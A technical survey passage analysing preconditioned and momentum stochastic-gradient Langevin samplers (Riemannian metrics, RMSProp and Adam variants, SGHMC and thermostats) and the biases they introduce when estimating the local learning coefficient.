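An exact Fisher preconditioner is infeasible for a large network because inverting the matrix takes on the order of D³ operations. Γ also requires derivatives of the matrix, which Marceau-Caron and Ollivier describe as not readily available for neural networks. Practical samplers therefore approximate the matrix, update it slowly and leave out Γ. The approximation that takes the least computation is a diagonal metric built from RMSProp's running gradient sizes.

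The quasi-diagonal approximation of Marceau-Caron and Ollivier stores one extra vector of length D and takes about as much computation per step as ordinary backpropagation. With small steps, a sampler that uses the full Fisher matrix is insensitive to any change of coordinates. The diagonal approximation keeps this property only for rescalings of individual weights, and the quasi-diagonal version extends it to shifts and rescalings of each unit's activity. Nado and colleagues built a sampler in 2018 on K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix by products of much smaller matrices. Both methods have to be derived for each network structure.

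Yu, Williams and Klami (2023), in *Scalable Stochastic Gradient Riemannian Langevin Dynamics in Non-Diagonal Metrics*, tested two metrics that apply to any architecture. The Monge metric is

M = I + κ·ḡḡᵀ

where ḡ is a running average of the gradient and κ is a tuning constant. Its inverse shortens steps along ḡ by a factor of 1 + κ‖ḡ‖² and leaves all other directions alone. The sampler never has to store the matrix, so memory and computation grow only linearly with D. The identity matrix in the formula also means that M is never singular. But the metric can slow the chain in only one direction at a time, and near a minimum, where the average gradient is small, it should differ little from plain SGLD.

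The Shampoo metric comes from an optimiser of the same name. For a layer with a p × q weight matrix, it keeps one p × p and one q × q matrix of averaged gradient products, and combines fractional powers of the two. A layer of 1,200 × 1,200 weights requires storing 2.9 million numbers, compared with about two trillion for its full Fisher matrix. The result resembles the square root of the Fisher matrix, so if the gradients track the curvature, a 10,000-fold spread in curvature shrinks only to a 100-fold spread.

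Yu and colleagues first sampled from a funnel, a two-dimensional distribution that narrows sharply at one end, using exact gradients with added noise. After two million draws, plain SGLD had not reached the narrow end. Sampling with the Monge metric covered it best, but even those draws may not have followed the target distribution exactly. They then sampled the weights of networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on MNIST and of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average negative log-probability of the test labels, where lower is better. The horseshoe prior pulls most weights strongly towards zero but lets a few be large.

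| Metric | MNIST, Gaussian prior | MNIST, horseshoe prior | CIFAR-10, Gaussian prior | Seconds per epoch (MNIST, horseshoe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SGLD) | 0.193 | 0.081 | 0.463 | 56 |
| RMSProp | 0.189 | 0.063 | 0.475 | 58 |
| Monge | 0.178 | 0.069 | same as SGLD | 60 |
| Shampoo | 0.185 | 0.056 | 0.461 | 89 |

Across the experiments, Shampoo took 1.3 to 2.4 times as long per step as plain SGLD. The Monge metric took about as long per step as RMSProp, but it was hard to tune. On CIFAR-10 and on the smaller MNIST networks with a Gaussian prior, the best κ was zero, which reduces the method to plain SGLD. On one MNIST network, performance fell once κ passed 1.25, and Yu and colleagues often saw exploding gradients at large κ.

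The gains were large only with the horseshoe prior. On CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian prior, the difference between Shampoo and plain SGLD was about half the standard deviation between runs. The localising term in LLC estimation is also Gaussian, so the gains there may also be modest, though sampling near one degenerate minimum is a different problem from sampling a whole posterior. The scores also measure only prediction, like those in the MNIST test of the previous section.

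They defend leaving out Γ with an error bound. If each new gradient enters the running average with weight r, the omission adds a term of order r² to their bound on the squared error, and Shampoo used r = 0.01. They argue that the current position affects the metric only through the newest gradient. But if the chain moves little during the hundred or so steps that the average covers, the older gradients also come from nearby positions. The metric then follows the chain's position almost as closely as an exact G(w) would, so the chain should settle near π/G even though r is small. Reducing the step size makes this worse because the chain moves less while the average updates.

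### A Riemannian sampler for Turing machines

In singular learning theory, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, used a Riemannian sampler that includes Γ. To test whether the loss around a program can be used to learn how it works, they chose programs they already understood. Their parameters are the entries of a Turing machine's instruction table, with each instruction replaced by a probability distribution over possible instructions. The parameter space is thus a product of simplices, and an ordinary machine is a corner of it.

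They estimated susceptibilities, not LLCs. A susceptibility measures how the expected loss associated with one part of the machine responds when the data shift slightly towards a particular input. The estimate uses draws from a local distribution like the one for the LLC, but with the localising Gaussian replaced by a Dirichlet density, the standard distribution on a simplex. The Dirichlet's shape depends on γ, which pulls towards the machine's actual instructions, and on a boundary parameter, which concentrates probability near the edges of the simplex when it is below one.

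The sampler follows Patterson and Teh, with G = θ. For each entry θ, the update is

θ_new = | θ + (ε/2)·(ν − θ + β·g) + √(εθ)·η |

Here ν is the boundary parameter, plus γ if the entry stands for the machine's actual instruction. g is the downhill gradient of the loss, rescaled for the simplex, and β multiplies the loss directly, in the role of nβ. The absolute value reflects the chain back when it steps below zero. Since G = θ, the correction term Γ is 1. The localising density for θ is proportional to θ^(ν−1)·exp(−θ), so multiplying the slope of its logarithm by θ gives ν − 1 − θ, and adding Γ gives ν − θ. Without Γ, the chain would target θ^(ν−2)·exp(−θ), which has infinite mass near zero when ν = 0.01, the value for most entries.

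Snikkers and colleagues used a constant step size of 0.01 and exact gradients, since their set of inputs is small. For each of 38,019 machines, they ran four chains of 3,000 steps after 500 steps of burn-in.

The convergence check compared estimates for one machine using a similarity score that reaches 1 when two estimates relate the inputs to one another in the same way. The check required a score of 0.999 between the running estimate and the final one, because two different machines in a reference set scored as high as 0.995. The chain needed all 3,000 steps to reach that threshold. This shows that the estimate had stopped changing, but not whether it was biased.

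Snikkers and colleagues compared the Riemannian sampler with NUTS, a widely used sampler that adapts its path length and corrects for numerical error. With a boundary parameter of 1, agreement between the two samplers' final estimates was at least 0.988. The Riemannian sampler took 31 seconds per machine and NUTS took 236 to 373. Agreement fell to 0.82 at a boundary parameter of 0.1 and to 0.49 at 0.01, the value used in all the main experiments. Pairs of example machines with different algorithms score 0.4 to 0.6, so at this setting the choice of sampler matters about as much as the choice of algorithm. The disagreement does not show which sampler is wrong, because NUTS also performs poorly near the edges of the simplex, where it needs thousands of gradient evaluations per draw. They conclude that the comparison is informative only at a boundary parameter of 1.

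Their other results do not settle the matter. They prove that certain blocks of the susceptibility matrix have rank at most two and that the estimator obeys this bound for any number of draws, so the estimates had to obey it. They also prove that a machine with a symmetry has susceptibilities with the same symmetry. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates for five example machines deviated from symmetry by 0.005 to 0.04 where the symmetry holds and by 0.19 to 0.30 where it does not. However, a biased sampler that treats the symbols alike would also pass this test.

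None of these groups used a Riemannian sampler to estimate an LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark does not cover non-diagonal metrics either, because its samplers use at most one step-size factor per parameter. Snikkers and colleagues describe a machine that would make a good first test. It has a single error probability w and gives the wrong answer only if the same error occurs at all T steps. Its loss is proportional to w^(2T), so its second derivative at the minimum is zero whenever T is at least 2. They calculate that β times the average loss approaches 1/(2T), the exact learning coefficient.

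## SGLD with RMSProp and Adam step sizes

The position-dependent preconditioner with the lowest overhead comes from RMSProp, an optimiser for ordinary training. In *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) use RMSProp's scaling factor in SGLD to rescale both the gradient and the injected noise. Their sampler, RMSPropSGLD, works for any architecture and stores only one extra vector of length D.

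### The algorithm

For each parameter, the sampler keeps a running average v of the squared gradient. One step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch and compute the average gradient g of the loss over it.
2. Update the running average: v_new = b·v + (1 − b)·g².
3. Compute the parameter's factor: G = 1/(√v_new + s).
4. Move the weight. The drift is ε/2 times the sum of Γ and G times the gradient of the log posterior, and the injected noise has variance εG.

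Here b is the decay rate and s is the stability constant, which prevents division by zero. Li and colleagues call them α and λ and recommend 0.99 and 0.00001. At b = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last hundred steps. Li and colleagues start from random weights with v = 0 and shrink ε over time because they want to sample the whole posterior. They omit Γ in their experiments.

Hitchcock and Hoogland adapted the algorithm to LLC estimation. Their chain starts at the trained weights w₀, with v = 1 for every parameter, and ε stays constant. They also omit Γ. After updating v, the chain moves by

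w_new = w − (ε_i/2)·(nβ·g + γ·(w − w₀)) + √ε_i·η, where ε_i = ε/(√v + s)

Their pseudocode divides by √v̂ instead of √v and never defines v̂, which is probably a leftover from the Adam version. Their list of settings also omits the values of b and s, which both affect the result.

The localising pull does not enter v. v is meant to show which parameters have steep loss, and the pull is equally stiff in every direction, so including it would only make the differences between parameters harder to see. But the pull is part of the target density, so G has to multiply it along with the loss gradient. Li and colleagues treat their prior the same way.

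The starting value of v matters most for a chain that begins at a minimum. If v starts at 0, the first update gives √v = 0.1·|g| at b = 0.99, so the first step size is ten times larger than it would be with √v = |g|. Where the first gradient is almost zero, G jumps towards 1/s = 100,000. If v starts at 1, the chain begins as plain SGLD with step size ε and adapts as the initial 1 fades. For a direction with curvature 1 in the benchmark, the adaptation takes about 850 steps at b = 0.99 and 8,500 at b = 0.999. The documentation of Optax, a library of optimisers, notes that PyTorch starts RMSProp at 0 and the first version of TensorFlow at 1, and advises anyone reproducing a paper to check which value the paper used.

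The defaults for b and s differ too. TensorFlow's version of the sampler and pysgmcmc's *SGLD* both set b to 0.95, which averages over only about 20 steps, and pysgmcmc sets s to 10⁻⁸.

Li and colleagues tested the sampler on posteriors but did not use it to estimate volumes. On a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 0.16 and 1, it estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD and its draws were less correlated, especially at large step sizes. On a logistic regression with 14 parameters, it produced many more effective samples, and its estimates of the weights were closer to those of a long, exact reference run. On MNIST, networks with two layers of 400 units misclassified 1.45% of test images when sampled with RMSPropSGLD and 1.64% with SGLD. The Gaussian and regression experiments test bias, but only on non-degenerate targets.

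### What the running average measures near a minimum

In training, a large gradient usually means that the weights are far from a minimum. An LLC chain stays close to one, so its gradients have a different source. On the quadratic loss, the batch gradient for one weight is a·w + ξ, where ξ is the batch error with variance c/m. Its average square is

a²/(nβa + γ) + c/m

The first term comes from the chain's distance from the minimum and is about a/(nβ). With c = a, the second term is a/m. In the benchmark's settings nβ is about 72,400 and m is 500, so batch noise makes up more than 99% of v. RMSPropSGLD adapts to curvature here only because gradient noise and curvature are proportional at the minimum of a model that can represent the data. In a network that fits its data badly, v still measures the noise, so the sampler takes small steps where gradients are noisy, whether or not the curvature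 is high.

With v ≈ a/m, the factor is G ≈ √(m/a). The ideal factor is proportional to 1/a, so RMSProp goes only half of the way on a logarithmic scale:

εGh ≈ ε·nβ·√(m·a)

With RMSProp, a hundredfold difference in curvature becomes a tenfold difference in εGh, the quantity that controls speed and accuracy. This increases the range of curvatures that one step size could work for from a factor of about 54 to 54², or about 2,900.

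The next table extends the earlier SGLD calculation to RMSPropSGLD. Each direction should contribute 0.5. Both samplers use the step size that makes a direction with curvature 1 contribute 10% too much, which is 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ for SGLD and 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ for RMSPropSGLD. The calculation ignores s and sets v to its average value.

| Curvature a | G | Contribution with SGLD | Contribution with RMSPropSGLD |
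|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 71 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 224 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 707 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sum (true value 3) | | 8.4 | 3.7 |

The estimate improves greatly in the flat directions, but the steepest direction still contributes twice its correct amount. In the ReLU-rescaling test, the largest α that one step size can handle would rise from about 2.7 to about 7.3, far short of the eight orders of magnitude that Lau and colleagues covered with factors set by hand.

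Because G grows with √m, the step size also depends on the batch size. Quadrupling the batch size doubles every effective step, so an ε tuned at one batch size does not carry over to another. The ε values of RMSPropSGLD and SGLD are also not directly comparable, as the two values above show.

### The stability constant

The constant s determines which directions get adapted steps. G follows the curvature a only while √v is larger than s, which requires a to be larger than about m·s². With batches of m = 500 and s = 0.00001, this limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸, far below the curvature at which γ = 1 stops a direction from counting toward the estimate. The limit rises to 5 with s = 0.1 and to 500 with s = 1. At s = 1, G is close to 1 for nearly every parameter, so the sampler is effectively plain SGLD.

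The effect of s also depends on whether it is added inside or outside the square root, and Optax allows either. A value of 0.00001 inside the root has about the same effect as 0.003 outside it.

A very small s also causes problems. The outgoing weights of a ReLU unit that never activates on the data have gradients of exactly zero, so v decays to zero and G rises to 1/s. At the step sizes in the table, with s = 0.00001, these weights spread to a standard deviation of about 1 within the burn-in, the most that γ = 1 allows. Plain SGLD would have moved them about 0.04. Moving them is harmless while the unit stays inactive, but other weights are also moving and may activate it. Raising s to 0.01 would limit the spread to about 0.09. If s is much smaller than 0.00001, the chain can diverge along these weights, because εγ/s has to stay below 4.

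### What leaving out Γ does

G depends on the chain's position through v, so the exact sampler needs the correction term. For one parameter, ignoring s, differentiating G with respect to the current weight gives

Γ = −(1 − b)·g·g′ / v^(3/2)

where g′ is the derivative of the batch gradient with respect to that weight. Li and colleagues call this manageable to compute, since G is diagonal, but drop it to save time. They justify this with a bound. Leaving out Γ adds a term of order (1 − b)²/b³ to the mean squared error of any average computed from the chain. At b = 0.99 this is about 0.0001. At the library default of 0.95 it is 28 times larger.

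The bound absorbs its most important term, v^(−3/2)·g′, into a constant. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming that the first and second derivatives of the loss are bounded, but that does not bound the term, because v can be arbitrarily small. Near a minimum, with batches of 500, v^(−3/2) is about 11,000 in a direction of curvature 1 and about 350 million in a direction of curvature 0.001. The stability constant s makes the bound finite, but at s = 0.00001 the limit is about a billion times g′. The theorem also requires ε to shrink over time, whereas LLC chains keep it fixed. Later work has still relied on the bound. In *Batch Normalization Preconditioning for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Lange, Deng and colleagues (2023) built a preconditioner from the statistics of each layer's inputs and cited the bound to justify leaving out Γ, which they describe as a small sacrifice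 in accuracy.

The factor 1 − b is also misleading. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the running average scales Γ down by this factor, and that the bias remains unless G is nearly constant wherever the posterior has its mass. As with the Shampoo metric, the older gradients matter too, because the chain moves slowly. In directions that one step size can serve, a weight needs between about 700 and 39,000 steps to forget where it was, while v covers only the last hundred. The chain therefore settles near π/G. Adding back the Γ above, which counts only the newest gradient, would supply about 1% of the correction that the chain needs. (Rajpal and colleagues also print the density as the posterior divided by G, but in their notation G is the inverse of the preconditioner, so their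 formula is upside down.)

How far π/G lies from π depends on what v follows. Suppose first that v equals the local squared gradient of the full loss and s is negligible. Then G = 1/|L′|, and the chain settles on

π(w)·|L′(w)|

The sampler moves quickly through the bottom of the valley, where gradients are small and steps are long, and spends more time on the slopes. For L = w^(2k), the extra factor is proportional to |w|^(2k−1), so nβ·w^(2k) follows a gamma distribution with shape 1 instead of 1/(2k), whatever k is. The estimate would be 1 instead of 1/2 for a parabola, and 1 instead of 1/4 for a fourth power. It would equal the number of weights that affect the loss and contain no information about degeneracy. In a non-degenerate model it would be D, twice the largest value that λ can take there.

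Batch noise prevents this at a non-degenerate minimum by adding a nearly constant floor of a/m to v, so G hardly changes as the chain moves. With batches of 500, the estimate for a parabola is only 0.7% too high even if v follows the position perfectly. With batches of 72,000 it would be 42% too high, and with exact gradients it would be double the true value. Larger batches thus reduce the direct error from batch noise but increase the error from the missing Γ. Labels without noise have the same effect as exact gradients, so RMSPropSGLD would be a poor choice for the noise-free linear networks that Lau and colleagues sampled with plain SGLD.

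At a degenerate minimum, the floor on v can disappear. The one-weight model from the previous section predicts w² and has a λ of 1/4. Its Fisher information is 8w², so the batch noise contributes 8w²/m to v, and this term is zero at the minimum. The chain then settles on a density proportional to |w|·exp(−nβw⁴), which gives an estimate of 1/2. For a model that predicts any power w^k, the true λ is 1/(2k), but the estimate is still 1/2, the value for a non-degenerate direction.

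The stability constant reduces this error, at the expense of the adaptation. The table assumes small steps, batches of 500 and a million examples.

| Stability constant s | Step size at curvature 0.001 ÷ step size at curvature 100 | Estimate for the w² model (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 314 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 186 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.25 |

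Averaging v over many more steps would also help, because v is nearly constant when the average covers the chain's whole range. In the middle of the workable range, this requires a decay rate of about 0.9998 or more, far above the usual defaults.

Omitting Γ probably affects real networks less than the one-weight model, where the flat direction coincides with a weight. In a network, most weights take part in many directions at once, and the steep directions keep v away from zero wherever the chain goes. But G then stays small along the flat direction too, so the sampler gains little speed there. A diagonal preconditioner speeds up a flat direction only when that direction lines up with individual weights, which is also when omitting Γ does the most harm.

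A further error, which does not depend on position, arises because the newest gradient is part of the average that divides it. An unusually large gradient therefore shrinks its own step, which slightly weakens the drift relative to the injected noise. When Gaussian batch noise dominates v, the variance of the weight is too large by a fraction of about 1 − b, which is 1% at the decay rate that Li and colleagues recommend and 5% at the two libraries' default.

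### AdamSGLD

Adam is an optimiser that combines RMSProp's scaling with a running average of the gradient itself. Hitchcock and Hoogland's AdamSGLD does the same for the sampler. It keeps a second average,

u_new = b₁·u + (1 − b₁)·g

and replaces g with u in the drift. The noise still has variance ε_i, matched to the rescaled drift. Adam usually sets b₁ to 0.9, so that u covers about the last ten gradients, and the decay rate of v to 0.999.

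Averaging the gradient smooths individual steps but does not remove the error from batch noise. Each batch's error enters the drift with a smaller weight but stays there longer, so its total effect over many steps is the same. On the quadratic loss, in directions that move slowly compared with the average, batch noise adds the same variance as it does without averaging. The drift also lags because it uses gradients from the chain's earlier positions. A lag of T steps increases the variance by a fraction of εGh·T/2. For b₁ = 0.9 the lag is 9 steps, which adds about 1% at the upper end of the workable range and less elsewhere. So on a quadratic, AdamSGLD should have nearly the same bias as RMSPropSGLD. Its benefit is that one unusual batch cannot move the chain far in a single step.

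The published pseudocode also has two problems with Adam's bias correction. Adam divides u and v by 1 − b₁^t and 1 − b₂^t, where b₂ is the decay rate of v and t is the step number, to compensate for averages that start at zero. Hitchcock and Hoogland count steps from t = 0, so the first division is by zero, and an implementer has to use t + 1. They also start v at 1, so the correction inflates it. At b₂ = 0.999, the first corrected value is about 1,000, which makes the first steps about 30 times smaller than plain SGLD's. The effect fades within about 8,500 steps for a direction of curvature 1 and 15,000 for a curvature of 0.001. The benchmark's burn-in covers this period, but a short chain would stay near its starting point.

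### Samplers whose noise and drift do not match

Hitchcock and Hoogland attribute AdamSGLD to *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts* (Kim, Song and Liang, 2020), but that paper's method is a different algorithm. It leaves the gradient unscaled, injects noise of equal variance into every parameter, and adapts by adding a term to the drift, equal to a constant A times u/√(v + s). Since the noise has constant variance, Γ is zero, so Rajpal and colleagues are wrong to list this method among those whose error comes from omitting Γ. Its error comes from the added drift term, which pulls the chain towards the minimum with no extra noise to balance it.

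On the quadratic one can calculate the effect. Kim and colleagues compute u and v from the gradient of the whole log posterior, which is nβ times larger than g, so the ratio u/√v has a size of about 1. The gradient beside it has a typical size of about 3,200 for a direction of curvature 1 in the benchmark's settings. The extra term therefore strengthens the drift by a fraction

ρ = A·√(m/a)/nβ

and the direction contributes ½/(1 + ρ) to the estimate. With A = 1, ρ is 0.0003 at curvature 1 and 0.01 at curvature 0.001, so the sampler is nearly identical to SGLD. With A = 3,200, the term is large enough to double the speed at curvature 1, but the direction then contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. The adaptation speeds up the chain only to the extent that it biases the estimate.

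This conflicts with a theorem by Kim and colleagues that, for a sufficiently small ε, averages over the chain converge to the posterior averages. Their proof borrows an error bound from earlier work that assumed drift errors with mean zero. They argue that the bound still holds because their errors form an autoregressive sequence. But an error that always points towards the minimum does not average out, however long the chain runs. The problem is easiest to see in their simpler algorithm, which omits v and adds A times the plain average u to the gradient. In slow directions u is close to the gradient, so the drift is 1 + A times as strong as it should be, and with their typical setting of A = 1 the variance is half of what it should be.

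The experiments could not have exposed this. The one test on a Gaussian used A = 0.1 and 0.01, which changed the drift by about 4% and 1%. In another test, where the posterior had long, narrow ravines, the Adam version found the true parameters on four of five datasets and the version with the plain average on all five, while SGLD, SGHMC and RMSPropSGLD mostly failed. That test measures how well a sampler finds a minimum, but an LLC chain starts at a minimum and has to reproduce the volume around it.

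*Adaptively Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Bhardwaj, 2019) does the opposite, scaling the noise but not the drift. The variance of the injected noise is proportional to the recent variance of the gradient, so it is largest in steep directions, where RMSPropSGLD injects the least noise. Bhardwaj designed the method for training and evaluated it by its accuracy on CIFAR-10. It would fail as a sampler for the LLC. On the quadratic with c = a, the noise variance and the pull towards the minimum both grow in proportion to the curvature, so every weight ends up with the same spread. Each direction then contributes to the estimate in proportion to its curvature. The estimate is therefore proportional to the sum of the curvatures, which changes under the ReLU rescaling that leaves λ unchanged.

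### One adaptive step size for all parameters

Rajpal and colleagues adapt the step size without computing Γ, building on a momentum sampler from *A Langevin sampling algorithm inspired by the Adam optimizer* (2025). Their version, SA-SGLD, uses one step size for all parameters. It keeps a running average of the squared length of the whole gradient and shortens the step when this average is large, within fixed upper and lower limits. The chain therefore takes too many steps in regions where the steps are short, but weighting each draw by its step size corrects this exactly, with almost no extra computation.

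The same reweighting would not work for RMSPropSGLD. Even in the simplest case, where each factor depends only on its own parameter, the correct weight for a draw is the product of all D factors. With millions of parameters, a few draws would carry nearly all of the total weight.

A step size shared by all directions cannot correct for differences in curvature between them. On a quadratic loss, SA-SGLD has the same narrow range as plain SGLD. It helps when the steepness changes along the chain's path. On MNIST with a horseshoe prior, Rajpal and colleagues measured a test loss of 0.080 for SA-SGLD and 0.086 for SGLD. With a Gaussian prior, they found no benefit (0.193 against 0.192). SA-SGLD also kept working at an average step size of 0.5, where SGLD diverged. In LLC estimation, it would guard against sudden steep regions, but the directions that mix slowly would remain slow.

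## Momentum samplers and the stochastic gradient thermostat

SGLD moves slowly along flat directions because its random pushes are independent and partly cancel, so after t steps the chain has travelled only about √t step lengths. A momentum sampler gives each weight a velocity that persists from step to step, so each push keeps moving the weight in the same direction for a while.

The standard method is stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, derived from a sampler that simulates a frictionless physical system. Each weight w has a momentum p, and one step computes

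p_new = (1 − α)·p − ε·(nβ·g + γ·(w − w₀)) + √(2αε)·η

w_new = w + p_new

Here α is the friction, a number between 0 and 1 unrelated to the rescaling factor in the ReLU test. Momentum decays over about 1/α steps. At α = 1, no momentum carries over between steps, and the update is SGLD with step size 2ε.

With exact gradients, momentum greatly reduces the number of steps needed. Suppose a quadratic loss is a million times less stiff in one direction than in another, and the step size makes the variance in the steep direction 10% too large. SGLD then needs about 6.3 million steps to bring the flat direction to 90% of its correct variance, while SGHMC needs about 3,900 if α is tuned to the flat direction (about 0.0012). The number of steps is proportional to the stiffness ratio for SGLD and to its square root for SGHMC.

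### What batch noise does to the gain

Chen and colleagues compare the frictionless sampler to a hockey puck on ice, with batch noise acting as a random wind that adds energy without limit. They proved that this sampler does not preserve the target distribution, and in a test on a distribution with two peaks, its samples were far from the truth. Friction removes the extra energy and, as *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains, makes the errors from earlier batches decay geometrically.

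For exact sampling, the friction has to match the total noise, including the part that comes from the batches. Write the variance that batch noise adds to the momentum at each step as 2Bε. In the notation of the earlier quadratic calculation,

B = ε(nβ)²c/(2m)

Chen and colleagues subtract an estimate of B from α in the injected noise, so that the two sources together add up to 2αε. The simplest choice is an estimate of zero, which Hitchcock and Hoogland also use in their benchmark. The variance of a weight then settles at

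v = (1/h) × (1 + B/α) / (1 − εh/(2(2 − α)))

At α = 1 this is the SGLD formula. Chen and colleagues justify estimating B as zero by noting, correctly, that B vanishes as ε goes to zero. But the error B/α and the chain's speed in directions where friction dominates are both proportional to ε/α, so reducing the error slows the chain in those directions by the same factor.

In the example above, with the benchmark's batches and c = a, the variance in the steep direction would be about 22,000 times too large. Low friction makes the momentum retain the useful gradient signal for longer, but it retains the batch errors for just as long. Raising α until the error falls to 10% brings SGHMC back to SGLD's window, a factor of about 54 in stiffness, and no choice of α does much better.

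If B were known exactly in every direction, the window would widen to about 540. Batch noise could then supply all the noise in the steepest direction, whereas without the subtraction it can supply only a tenth.

Momentum does better in published comparisons with SGLD than in this calculation. Chen and colleagues drew ten million samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.9, and SGHMC gave a smaller error in the covariance with much less correlation between draws. However, they added gradient noise of equal size in both directions, although the curvatures differ by a factor of 19. Near the minimum of a model that fits its data, the noise would be larger in the steeper direction. On a film-rating task, where the gradient noise came from minibatches, the two samplers had nearly the same prediction error (0.8411 for SGHMC and 0.8412 for SGLD).

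### A friction that adjusts itself

B is hard to estimate. *Bayesian Sampling Using Stochastic Gradient Thermostats* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2014) proposes measuring its effect instead. If the sampler is correct, the squared momentum averages ε per parameter. Physicists call half the squared momentum kinetic energy, and its average defines a temperature. Unaccounted batch noise raises this temperature above its correct value, and the sampler can detect the increase from its momenta.

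Their method, the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT), keeps the injected noise fixed at a level A and lets the friction vary:

p_new = (1 − α)·p − ε·(nβ·g + γ·(w − w₀)) + √(2Aε)·η

w_new = w + p_new

α_new = α + ‖p_new‖²/D − ε

The friction α starts at A. It rises when the mean squared momentum is above ε and falls when it is below. With small steps, the mean squared momentum settles at ε(A + B)/α, which equals ε when α = A + B. The friction therefore settles at the value needed to balance the total noise, so B does not have to be estimated in advance.

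Ding and colleagues demonstrated this on a distribution with two peaks, with B = 1 and no injected noise. At a fixed friction of 0.1 the chain moved almost at random, and at 10 it got stuck in one peak. With the thermostat, the friction settled at 1 and the chain sampled accurately. When they estimated the mean of a Gaussian from batches of 10, SGNHT was accurate at every setting, while SGHMC needed small steps and large injected noise. For an MNIST classifier with batches of 20, SGHMC diverged at the largest step size when the injected noise was small, but SGNHT did not.

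*Improving the stability of the covariance-controlled adaptive Langevin thermostat* (2025) uses this ability to argue for momentum samplers in general, since SGLD with a fixed step size cannot remove excess noise. *Adaptive Thermostats for Noisy Gradient Systems* (Leimkuhler and Shang, 2015) improved the numerical scheme for the same dynamics, reducing the error from finite steps.

The thermostat adjusts the friction too slowly for LLC estimation. Each step changes α by ε times the relative excess in temperature, so the friction needs on the order of α/ε steps to adjust. In the benchmark's settings, if ε/α is set so that a direction of curvature 1 has a temperature 10% too high, this takes about 50 million steps. Over a chain of 50,000 steps, the friction would change by about 0.01%, and SGNHT would behave almost exactly like SGHMC. This may be why the two perform so similarly in the benchmark.

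The general form of the thermostat that Ding and colleagues derive can remedy this, because it divides ‖p‖² − Dε by a free constant instead of by D. A constant a thousand times smaller than D makes the friction respond a thousand times faster. In a network with millions of parameters, the average squared momentum is so precise that the friction would still fluctuate very little.

### Unequal noise

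The thermostat is exact, in the limit of small steps, when the gradient noise is Gaussian, has the same size in every direction and does not depend on position. *Relativistic Monte Carlo* (2016) states these conditions and notes that gradient noise in general meets none of them, although experiments still show better stability and mixing. The two-peak and Gaussian-mean tests of Ding and colleagues each had a single parameter, so the noise was automatically the same size in every direction.

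Suppose now that direction i has gradient noise B_i. One friction α serves them all, so the temperature of direction i, relative to the correct value, is (A + B_i)/α. The thermostat sets only the average temperature to 1, which makes α equal to A plus the average of B. Direction i therefore runs at

T_i = (A + B_i) / (A + average B)

On a quadratic loss with small steps, a direction that should contribute ½ to the LLC estimate contributes T_i/2.

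If half of the directions are flat and free of gradient noise, and the other half have B = A, then the average of B is A/2 and the friction settles at 1.5A. The flat half runs at 2/3 of the correct temperature and the noisy half at 4/3. Flat directions contribute nothing to the LLC at any temperature, so their lower temperature does not offset the higher temperature of the noisy half, and the estimate is a third too high. Without the thermostat, the friction would be A, the noisy half would run at twice the correct temperature, and the estimate would be double the true value.

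How much the thermostat helps depends on how many directions are flat:

| Share of directions that are steep and noisy (B = A) | Estimate ÷ true LLC with the thermostat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2 |

This error is awkward for LLC estimation because it grows with the degeneracy being measured. At the same settings, two networks with different numbers of flat directions would have different relative errors, and the more degenerate one would look less degenerate than it is.

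At a non-degenerate minimum, the estimate is correct even when the noise is very unequal across directions. Each direction contributes T_i/2 and the temperatures average 1, so the contributions sum to D/2 once all directions have equilibrated. For example, with the six curvatures from 100 down to 0.001 in the RMSPropSGLD table, noise proportional to curvature, and A = 0, the steepest direction contributes 2.7 and the other five together contribute 0.3, which gives the correct total of 3. A sampler can therefore pass a test on non-degenerate models even if its temperature is wrong in every direction.

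Setting A = 0 has another drawback here, because a flat direction without gradient noise then gets no noise at all, and the chain stops moving along it once its initial momentum dies away. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024), a paper on a software library, calls this choice reasonable because A sets only the level of the injected noise and does not appear in the deterministic part of the dynamics.

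Gradient noise that depends on position is also a problem for the thermostat. Ding and colleagues assume that the noise is constant, arguing that with much data the posterior is narrow and the noise hardly varies across it. This argument fails at a degenerate minimum. In the one-weight model that predicts w², the gradient noise is proportional to w². More data brings the draws closer to zero, but the noise shrinks with them and is still zero at the centre of the posterior. *Covariance-Controlled Adaptive Langevin Thermostat for Large-Scale Bayesian Sampling* (2015) also disputes the assumption. Its sampler estimates the covariance of the gradient noise as it runs, adds friction to match, and uses the thermostat only to correct the remaining error.

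### The benchmark's pseudocode

Hitchcock and Hoogland included SGNHT among their five samplers, but their printed algorithm differs from the original in four places. *sgmcmc* (2017), a paper on an R package, gives the original in the same notation.

| | Ding and colleagues | Hitchcock and Hoogland |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the gradient | ε | ε/2 |
| Variance of the injected noise | 2Aε, with A fixed | 2αε, with α changing |
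| Change in friction | ‖p‖²/D − ε | ‖p‖/D − ε |
| Momentum that moves the weights | new | old |

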